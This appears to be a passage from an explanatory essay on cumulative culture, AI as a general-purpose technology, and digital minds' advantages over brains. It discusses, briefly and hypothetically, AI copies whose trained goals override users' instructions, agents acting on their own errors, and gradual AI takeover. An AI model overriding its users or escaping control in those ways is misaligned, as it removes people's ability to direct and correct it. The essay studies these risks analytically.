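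Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, extend the argument from camps to civilisations. They propose a feedback loop in which groups with better shared techniques, such as irrigation, extract more from their surroundings, grow larger and spread those techniques further. In the figures they use, the human population grew from about 4.4 million when farming began to 990 million at the start of the industrial revolution and 8 billion now. That is roughly an 1,800-fold increase in about 10,000 years, with no sign that individual brains improved to match.

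The best reason to doubt that intelligence alone explains human dominance is that much of this dominance is recent. People and their livestock now far outweigh wild land mammals, and most of that imbalance has arisen since 1850. Nobody thinks people's brains grew many times more powerful in that time, and something that stayed the same cannot explain the change by itself. Intelligence could still have been necessary, since gorillas would not have built irrigation canals however many of them there were.

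Cooperation alone is not enough either. Some ants live in colonies of millions and have farmed fungus for far longer than people have farmed wheat. But ants cannot decide to try a new crop and teach a neighboring colony to grow it. Human cooperation differs because it gives people more others to learn from and more help in applying what they learn.

### How a population can forget

If knowledge belongs to a population, losing people might mean losing knowledge. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) develops this idea to explain the history of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had hundreds more. At one site, Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen by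 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago onward.

In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last. Most copiers fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment. He uses α for how far a typical copier falls short, β for how widely copiers' results vary, and N for the number of learners. He assumes that the results follow a particular lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is then:

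change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The −α term is the loss in copying. The rest is the gain from having many people try, because the next generation copies the best attempt, and the best of a thousand is usually better than the best of ten. The logarithm ln N grows slowly, by about 0.69 each time the number of learners, N, doubles. A skill improves when the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), so the ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on.

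| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 83 |
| 6 | About 230 |
| 7 | About 620 |
| 8 | About 1,700 |
| 9 | About 4,550 |
| 10 | About 12,400 |

N counts only learners. Henrich leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which reduces the estimated 4,000 people who lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived to about 1,000 learners, or 800 without the elderly. A population with 1,000 learners could keep only skills with an α/β below about 7.5. For a skill with an α/β of 9, the threshold is about 4,550 learners, which would require about 18,000 people in all.

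The model explains why Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools vanished. A population too small to keep hard skills can still improve easy ones. Other researchers have suggested that Tasmanians gave up some tools because they were not worth the trouble in Tasmania's cold, windy climate. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania to Tierra del Fuego, which is further south and has a similar climate. People there hunted many of the same kinds of animals with bows, nets and harpoons, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

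### The case against the Tasmania model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticize both the assumptions and the evidence behind the formula, which assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person. If people copy whatever is most common, or copy only their parents, population size no longer affects skill. If they copy at random, population size matters only within a certain range. Field studies suggest that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, at least early in life.

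Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. He showed that when people copy the best person some of the time and their parents the rest of the time, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. This version, however, generously assumes that nothing is lost, on average, when people learn from their parents. If parents' skills also decayed when copied, a population would need more learners to make up for the loss.

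The critics also dispute what happened in Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that making one only required breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts, while the critics say they were seaworthy. They also disagree about fish. Henrich says that Tasmanians stopped eating it about 3,800 years ago, but he concedes that the fish bones in older deposits may have come from the stomachs of seals.

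Tests in other societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other factor as an influence on technology. Only two supported a population effect, and four of the others found that tool complexity followed environmental risk instead. The support comes from studies of people who produce their own food. For example, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups. The result may also depend on how complexity is measured. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found a much smaller role for population when it measured complexity by how far the parts of a technology depend on one another.

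Henrich's formula is therefore a poor guide to how many people it takes to keep a particular tool. The wider case for cumulative culture still holds, because it never depended on the Tasmanian case. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak because the people who knew how to build one died, not because average skill slowly declined.

### Elephants and moths

AI Impacts lists the serious objection that elephants are cleverer than moths but do not dominate them. If intelligence generally brought power over other species, cleverer animals should tend to control less clever ones. Instead, many of the cleverest animals, including elephants and all the great apes, are in danger of extinction.

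Defenders of the second species argument can reply that intelligence has this effect only above some threshold, which humans have crossed and elephants have not. This reply would seem ad hoc without a mechanism, but Henrich's formula shows how such a threshold could arise, whatever its faults as an account of Tasmania. In a species that lives in groups with 150 learners and has an α/β of 6 for some useful skill, each generation is a little worse at the skill than the last. In a second species with groups of the same size, slightly better copying lowers the ratio to 5.5, and each generation is a little better. After a thousand generations, only the second species has a technology. Elephants and moths would both be below the threshold, so comparing them could not show what intelligence does above it.

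A simulation in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) gives some support for this. It modelled foragers who had to find out which mushrooms were poisonous and who varied in how many of a mushroom's features they could take in. When the foragers could take in very little, learning from others barely helped, because their neighbours knew as little as they did. Social learning helped most at moderate levels of ability, and less as the foragers became able to work everything out for themselves. Newborn foragers inherited no knowledge, so the simulation concerns how social learning gets started, not what happens once knowledge accumulates.

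Other conditions may matter as much as mental ability. Pinker suggests that human ancestors already had several traits that made extra intelligence more useful: grasping hands, an upright walk that left those hands free, a diet that included meat, and a life in groups. Without hands, for example, even a very intelligent dolphin would have a hard time making tools.

The threshold reply weakens the second species argument. If degrees of intelligence hardly matter below the threshold, that explains why elephants do not rule moths, but it is no evidence that they matter above it, where both people and superintelligent machines would be. Only one living species has crossed the threshold, so biology offers no case of one technological species meeting a more intelligent one. Neanderthals come closest, since they made complex tools and died out after *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory, but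 nobody knows whether they were less intelligent. The better-documented meetings were between groups of humans. Franklin's officers were no less intelligent than the Netsilik, and the Europeans who took over most of Tasmania over the following decades of contact were no more intelligent than the Tasmanians. In both cases, the group that had inherited more of the knowledge needed in that situation had the advantage.

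### From one clever mind to many

If culture explains most of human dominance, a single machine that reasoned better than any human would not gain power for that reason alone. It would need knowledge that no one can get by thinking, such as how a particular factory runs or how a new material behaves, and it would need others to act with it. It would, however, start with more knowledge than Franklin's men had, because developers train AI systems on much of what people have written down. Franklin's men had a library, but it did not contain what the Netsilik knew.

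The cultural explanation also suggests that machines could gain power without any single one being superintelligent. Humans took tens of thousands of years to develop their technology partly because every generation had to learn everything again, with losses each time. Software can pass on some of what it has learned by exact copying. In Henrich's formula, that would reduce α to zero for those skills, and thousands of learners would no longer be needed. Exact copies add nothing new, so the machines would still have to experiment and keep what worked. A large group of machines that could do this and cooperate would have what made humans powerful, even if none were cleverer than the cleverest person.

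## How did earlier general-purpose technologies change the world, and does AI fit the pattern?

AI already meets two of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria for a general-purpose technology, since it keeps improving and makes further inventions easier. It is well on the way to meeting the third, spreading to most sectors of the economy. Printing, steam and electricity each took decades or longer to change the economy, and people who see AI as a normal technology expect it to be slow for similar reasons.

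### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had opened presses in 205 European cities, about 11% of the total, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Many historians rank printing among the most important inventions, yet economists have found no evidence of its effects in figures for national income or productivity. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked for those effects in individual cities instead.

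He found that cities with a press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities. In his main regression, the advantage was 0.19 log points, enough to make a city with a press about a fifth larger than a similar one without. He estimated that printing accounted for 18% of European city growth in that century.

Dittmar gives two reasons to doubt that printers chose cities that were about to boom. The cities that got presses had grown no faster than others in the century before 1500. Also, only a few men in Mainz knew how to make movable type at first. The craft spread outwards from there, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses early whatever their prospects. When he used distance from Mainz to predict which cities got a press, the effect of the press on growth was still very large.

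The benefits of printing stayed local because books were heavy and easily ruined by damp. Shipping and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Much of the economic gain seems to have come from what people learned from books. Printers produced hundreds of manuals that taught merchants to work out interest, exchange rates and profit shares. The cities that gained most were ports, where merchants had the most use for those skills.

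City growth is an incomplete measure of printing's effects. Protestants relied on printing to spread the Reformation, which is one of the main reasons historians rank the technology so high. The religious wars that followed emptied some flourishing cities, and in the Netherlands, cities with presses grew more slowly in the sixteenth century than cities without them. Dittmar suggests that such conflicts may have offset some of the economic benefit. Judging printing by its effect on growth would therefore leave out its role in the Reformation or count it as a loss.

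### Steam

Economists use *growth accounting* to estimate how much a technology adds to growth. They add the contributions of extra machinery and efficiency gains, weighting each by its share of the economy. Because of this weighting, even a brilliant invention adds little at first. If steam power makes up 1% of an economy and becomes 5% more efficient every year, the efficiency gain adds only 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. If its share reaches 10%, the same rate of improvement adds ten times as much.

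Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, applied this method to nineteenth-century Britain. Steam contributed little to growth before 1830 and reached its potential only with high-pressure engines, after 1850. Its effect on growth peaked about a hundred years after James Watt's invention. In a companion paper, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2004), however, Crafts found that new technology as a whole accounted for all of the acceleration in output per worker during the industrial revolution.

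### Electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David showed that electricity's full productivity benefits took about four decades to arrive. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

Most of the delay came from having to reorganize factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners had to place machines where the shaft could reach them, even if another layout suited the work better. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange machines in the order workers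 used them. This often required a new building, and owners also had to give workers more autonomy and hire and train them differently. Nobody knew in advance how to run such a factory, so firms learned by experimenting.

All this rebuilding took money and effort that might otherwise have gone into output. In *General purpose technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) date the age of electrification in America from 1894 to 1930 and that of information technology from 1971. They found that productivity growth tended to be lower in both periods than at other times. A decade of disappointing productivity growth therefore doesn't rule out that a technology will matter a great deal.

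The lag has varied, though. Steam took about a century to reach its peak effect and electricity about 40 years to show its full benefits, while economists could see gains from computers by the mid-1990s, some 25 years after the start of Jovanovic and Rousseau's second period. Crafts compared steam, electricity and computing in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* and found that computing was already making a relatively large contribution before 1995. He thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from it sooner. These three cases are too few, and measured too differently, to establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that AI must take as long as electricity did.

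### From a model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor turned this history into a causal account of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but they reject treating it as something like a separate species, a habit they find among both optimists and pessimists. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because a better AI model doesn't affect the economy until somebody builds a product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations change how they work. The table follows Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

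| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much the product helps professionals | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
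| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of products | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

A hospital tool for predicting sepsis illustrates the gap between a method and a useful product. The software company Epic found the tool accurate in tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection. The test data included that information, but it was not available in a ward, where the tool was supposed to raise the alarm before doctors did.

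A system also takes longer to learn when its mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a practice game has no consequences. Self-driving cars improved by a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. That loop took over two decades because each round put people at risk on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each firm.

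In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

These delays come after a method has been invented, so Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. They make the point more strongly in a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), arguing that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They compare this with American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology has existed for decades and everyone can see the drawbacks of going without it.

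This makes their view harder to refute than it first appears, because how well a new model performs would not be evidence either way. They also say that if they are wrong, they are likely to be entirely wrong, and they concede in a footnote that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

By 2026 that concession had moved into the main text. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through self-improving AI. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation to study what holds AI's effects back. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine, where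 AI may well speed up drug discovery but new drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years. They treat this as a reason to ask whether testing could become faster, not as proof that AI will make little difference to medicine. In their account, people could deliberately remove some of the bottlenecks.

### AI as a social technology

Some social scientists think the comparison with engines and motors is incomplete, because steam and electricity transformed production only when people also built large firms, national markets and modern bureaucracies to organise it. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) propose that AI, like those institutions, is a social technology, by which they mean a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Their essay builds on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025),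 which argued that large models are best understood as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and that it is misleading to think of them as intelligent agents.

Farrell and Shalizi argue that large societies depend on simplified summaries, which they call *coarse-grainings*, because nobody can keep track of millions of other people. A price is one example. When a frost ruins the coffee harvest in Brazil, the price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Oslo buys less of it without knowing about the frost. Censuses and opinion polls also reduce information about many people to a few figures that officials can act on. On this view, a language model is a summary of an enormous body of text, and someone who asks it a question is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote that text.

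Every summary leaves things out. Farrell and Shalizi point out that developers train a statistical model to do well on average, so it does worse on rare cases and on people who seldom appear in the data. There may be no sign when this happens. Bureaucracies have always treated unusual people badly for much the same reason.

The evidence from the Polar Inuit and from tool use suggests that culture and cooperation explain most of human dominance. If so, a technology that reorganises both could matter a great deal without having a mind. Farrell and Shalizi agree, and think the real "Singularity", when machines transform human life beyond recognition, began two centuries ago with the industrial revolution and that AI is its latest stage.

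Farrell and Shalizi's comparison of AI to markets and bureaucracies still leaves reason for concern. Markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, yet they regularly override what particular people want, and Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that these systems can look monstrous to the people they harm. People could lose control over their future to a system of this kind even if it is not a second species.

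The comparison is weakest for AI systems that act. A price has effects only when people respond to it, and those people can refuse. Developers now build language models into agents that can rent a server, send an email and complete long tasks on a computer without a person deciding each step. Farrell and Shalizi consider it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about the models by themselves, but a company can give a system goals even if it would never have developed its own.

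### Why AI might spread faster

The best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and his co-authors. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest adopters set the pace. To use the sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its records and train its staff. To use a chatbot, a doctor only has to open it on a phone and ask whether a treatment plan has obvious faults. Because a chatbot can do many things and works in ordinary language, people can consult it at work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without reorganizing the workplace. They also think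 that slow adopters will matter less than fast ones, noting that some government archives still work on paper but the politicians in charge of them won office partly by being good at Twitter.

AI also spreads through a network that already exists. Printers had to carry their presses and skills from city to city, and electricity companies had to lay cables, but a new AI model can reach anyone with an internet connection on the day of its release. More than a billion people now use AI, about four years after ChatGPT's release.

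Narayanan and Kapoor answer that diffusion should be measured by how long people use a capability and what they use it for, not by whether it has been deployed. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. They also explain why AI's diffusion feels faster than it is. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the idea of the internet before they could afford it. Now each new AI capability becomes available immediately, and people repeatedly have to decide whether to use it.

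The guide's own example can also support the other side. By its account, use of thinking models rose dramatically with GPT-5 because the new version of ChatGPT chose automatically when to think. OpenAI removed the barrier without requiring users to learn anything or change their habits.

The two camps cite very different figures for how many doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The studies probably counted different things and may have reached different kinds of doctors. Because the figures differ sixfold, neither is a safe basis for a forecast.

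Finally, the AI Futures Project argues that AI, unlike the steam engine, can help with its own adoption. It could rewrite a company's procedures, fill in regulatory paperwork or persuade officials to cut red tape. The group expects AI companies to adopt it first, since they face few regulations, know the technology best and can use it to speed up their own research (see "What changes when a technology can do the inventing?"). Today's systems can already do some of the paperwork, but the claim about persuading officials assumes a superintelligence, so it cannot show that adoption will be fast before one exists.

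### Adoption and output in 2026

The evidence on reach now favours the critics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that nearly 53% of people were using generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* likewise found that people were taking up AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that this is partly because chatbots can be free, unlike computers. The low price helps explain the fast adoption but isn't evidence against it.

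AI use still appears shallow. Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay, which is a lot for a new product but equivalent to only about half a percent of American GDP. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" as of September. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk from Lee Vinsel's newsletter on technology, describes the pattern of adoption so far as normal and even boring. In this pattern, a few enthusiasts try things out, other people watch them, and most adopt a tool only once its usefulness is obvious.

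The wider economy looked ordinary as well, at least in the spring. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, reported the journalist Derek Thompson's assessment that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This fits their account, but it is weak evidence for it, because the history of steam and electricity suggests that the statistics would look much like this in the early years of any general-purpose technology, even one that later proved unlike all the others.

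Programming provides better evidence, because it is one of the first fields where people have had to adapt to AI. The same month, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built a whole operating system from a single prompt, for about $900 in fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not said how many attempts it took to write the prompt. Google had also released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody outside the company could check whether the agents had copied existing software.

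They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. If so, writing code is starting to take little human effort, but somebody still has to decide in detail what the code should do.

Some rough arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how far faster coding alone would speed up finished software. Suppose that programmers write code three times as fast as before and do everything else, such as testing, reviewing and deciding what to build, at the old speed. If writing code used to be 40% of the work behind a release, the time needed for a release falls to:

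0.60 + (0.40 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.73 of what it was

If coding is 40% of a software team's work and AI makes it three times as fast, the team could release about 1.4 times as much software as before. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 67%, because the other 60% of the work would take just as long. Factory owners had the same problem when they bought electric motors but kept the overhead shafts that drove their machines.

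Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that they repeatedly find that the parts of a job AI speeds up are seldom the ones that hold the job back, because earlier technologies have already delivered much of the available gain. The same arithmetic shows how they could be wrong, since the ceiling exists only while people do the other 60% of the work at their old speed. If AI systems took over the testing and reviewing too, the ceiling would rise, and if they took over everything, it would disappear. Demand could set another limit, because people have only so many hours to use new software, but that limit would not apply to software used by other programs.

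### Slow change and differences in kind

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, and AI takes until the 2060s to transform the economy, that would not show that AI is the same kind of thing as electricity. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, calls it a non sequitur to infer from gradual effects that a technology is ordinary. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but considers that the wrong question.

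History supports this objection. Farming took thousands of years to spread, but few historians would consider it less important than the telephone for that reason. Slow change also doesn't protect the people who are losing control. Europeans took more than two centuries to settle North America, and in most years a Native American living far from the frontier would have noticed little difference. Noah Smith's comparison between AI and the settlers would be just as strong if an AI takeover took that long.

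Slow adoption does give people time to adapt. In thirty years they can notice mistakes, pass laws and withdraw systems that go wrong, which they could not do in thirty days. Ngo and Carlsmith both think that human effort could prevent a loss of control, so for them a slower pace should lower the risk. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that someone who wants to misuse AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Their argument about misuse relies on society's ability to defend itself rather than on slow adoption.

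Most of the speed limits in their account come from people. Users need time to learn, managers are reluctant to reorganise, and legislatures are slow to act. These limits slowed steam and electricity because people decided where to use every engine and motor, and they will slow AI for as long as people decide where to use it. An AI agent running a company could adopt a better model overnight, with no staff to retrain. The two sides disagree partly about whether people will hand over such decisions, so the history of factories cannot settle their dispute.

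Some limits would remain even then, because a drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, and concrete takes the same time to set whether a person or an AI orders it. Other limits would remain only if people chose to keep them, for example by requiring a human signature before a bank lends money or a hospital changes a treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep many such limits, and describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. People never faced that choice with steam engines, because an engine could not run a factory by itself.

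## How do machine minds differ from tools and from brains?

A steam engine turned whatever shaft its owner connected to it and had no part in deciding what the factory made. An AI agent can take over some of those decisions, which is one reason to think AI differs in kind from earlier tools. Other reasons come from comparing AI with brains. Software runs on parts that are faster than neurons, does not have to fit inside a skull, and can be copied with everything it has learned.

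### Choosing the steps

By itself, a language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with other software. The user states a goal, and the model chooses the steps, proposing one action at a time, such as opening a web page. The software carries out each action and sends the result back to the model, which then proposes the next one. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or somebody stops it.

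According to OpenAI, its model GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, install software, and troubleshoot problems that appear on screen. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such computer work, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

Thermostats and chess programs also choose actions, but each works in one narrow setting. An agent that can operate an ordinary computer can do much of what an office worker does with one, and a bank or website may be unable to tell whether the agent or a person is using it. The agent can therefore stand in for its user. An error in a spreadsheet has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may act on its own error, such as by sending an email, before anyone notices.

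The physicist Qi (2026) describes the same step in science in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*. Once an AI system can run simulations or control instruments, it can do some of the work it previously only described. Qi would count a system as a collaborator when it contributes about as much to a project as a graduate student who earns co-authorship. This standard measures usefulness, and a system could meet it without having any aim beyond its current task, so meeting it would not settle Ngo's doubt about whether AI agents will pursue large-scale goals.

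Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, goes further and calls these systems "beings". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the systems are "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency goes away if Hinton is wrong, but the argument about control doesn't depend on whether machines have experiences. A program without them could still empty a bank account, and its owner could still run a thousand copies.

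### Faster parts and no skull

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the advantages of digital minds over brains, and AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The table gives some of these advantages with his figures and adds the situation in late 2026.

| Feature | Brains | Computers | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of parts | Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second | Chips run at about 2 billion cycles a second | Exists |
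| Speed of signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second | Exists |
| Size | Must fit inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse or more | Exists |
| Copying | Impossible | Exact | Exists |
| Sharing what one has learned | Through teaching and practice | By combining changes to the software | Exists in training, mostly projected for systems at work |
| Common purpose | Hard to achieve in large groups | Every copy could have the same goal | Projected |

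The chip's parts are ten million times as fast as neurons, but that does not make an AI system think ten million times as fast as a person. A large model does billions of calculations to produce each word, while the brain's nearly 100 billion neurons all work at once. If Astra thought ten million times as fast as a person, the tasks it does in 40 minutes would take a person about 760 years.

Customers can, however, buy speed. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will run its Claude Fable 5.2 model 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, which no human expert can offer.

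Slow signals also limit how large a brain can be. Bostrom calculates that if any two parts of a brain must exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, the brain can be no larger than about a tenth of a cubic metre. A computer could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet the same time limit. Human brains are far smaller than they could be, since more than seventy would fit in a tenth of a cubic metre. Skulls and the supply of food stopped their growth much earlier. Size alone also brings little power, since sperm whales have brains five times as large as ours.

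The last row of the table is the least certain. Bostrom imagines a "copy clan", a group of identical programs that share a goal and so avoid the quarrels of human organisations. But identical programs can receive different instructions. One copy of a model might haggle for a buyer while another haggles for the seller. Copies would form a clan only if goals from their training overrode their users' instructions.

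### Why nobody can copy an expert

A neural network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Brains also store knowledge in the strength of connections, but each brain's connections suit its own neurons and would be useless in another brain. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) calls this kind of computing "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Digital weights work on any suitable computer, so they can outlast the machine that first ran them.

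A person can pass on knowledge only by getting someone else to imitate what they say and do, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Qi notes that books carry only part of what experts know. A research paper reports the result but usually leaves out the failed attempts and practical tricks, which newcomers have to learn by working alongside someone who knows them. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak when an epidemic killed the people who knew how to build it. Knowledge stored in a file of model weights would have survived the epidemic.

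Digital copies of a model can also share what they learn. Developers start many copies with the same weights and train each on different text. Each copy computes a change to every weight, the computers average those changes, and all the copies apply the average. If one copy would raise a certain weight by 0.04 and another by 0.02, both raise it by 0.03. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his lecture at Queen's University in Canada, Hinton compares this to a thousand students who each take one course and all end up knowing the content of a thousand courses.

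### A sentence against a trillion weights

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes, he says in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. The ratio is:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000,000

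On these figures, one exchange between copies carries as much information as ten billion sentences. But in a Hobart lecture, Hinton used a billion bits for the copies, which equals ten million sentences, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the talk, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

Either ratio measures how much data the copies send, not how much they learn. Many of the changes may be tiny or repeat what other copies have found. A 100-bit sentence can also have a large effect because the listener already knows so much. "The bridge is out", for example, changes a driver's whole route. Hinton's claim about the result is better supported, which is that large models store far more facts than any one person knows. He says GPT-5 does this with only about 1% as many connections as a human brain.

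Averaging works only between models with identical structure. Otherwise, one model has to learn from another's outputs, a method called *distillation*. This is closer to human teaching but conveys much more information. When a model predicts the next word, it gives a probability to each of about 32,000 candidates, and a learner can copy all of those probabilities instead of a single right answer. Even so, Hinton's paper *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) describes distillation as less effective than sharing weights.

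Bostrom imagined a billion copies of an AI pooling their experience every hour, so that each would know what the others had learned. Developers pool learning like this during training, but the copies people use at work mostly keep the same weights until the next version comes out. These copies can leave written notes for one another, but writing is the same narrow channel that people use. In April 2026, Qi still listed continuous learning among the things AI needs before it can make original discoveries.

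### A thousand and one experts

Some rough arithmetic shows how much difference copying makes. These assumptions are invented, except for the prices, which are the ones Mowshowitz gives for Fable 5.2:

- A human expert needs ten years of training, and there are enough teachers to train a thousand people at once.
- A model takes six months to train and ends up as good at the job as the human expert.
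- The model has a trillion weights, each of which takes up eight bits, and the network moves ten billion bits a second.
- Each copy reads 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes 1 million in a working day, 250 days a year.
- Computing costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and enough chips are available.

Training the first human expert takes ten years, and training a thousand more takes another ten years and 10,000 person-years of study. Training the model takes six months. Copying its weights to another computer takes 8 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Many computers can load the file at the same time, so a thousand copies could be at work the same day.

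Copying a machine mind costs almost nothing, but running each copy costs (10 × $8) + (1 × $40) = $120 a day. That comes to $30,000 a year, which is less than most experts earn, and $30 million a year for a thousand copies. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that many tasks are not worth even the current price of Fable 5.2. The number of copies at work therefore depends on how many chips exist and how much the work is worth.

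The most generous assumption is that the model is as good as the expert. For most whole jobs this is not yet true.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually produce the other two.

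A thousand copies of a model would be a step towards the collective form, which works best on jobs that split into parts. Ten people looking for the same fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person, but someone who thought and typed ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time.

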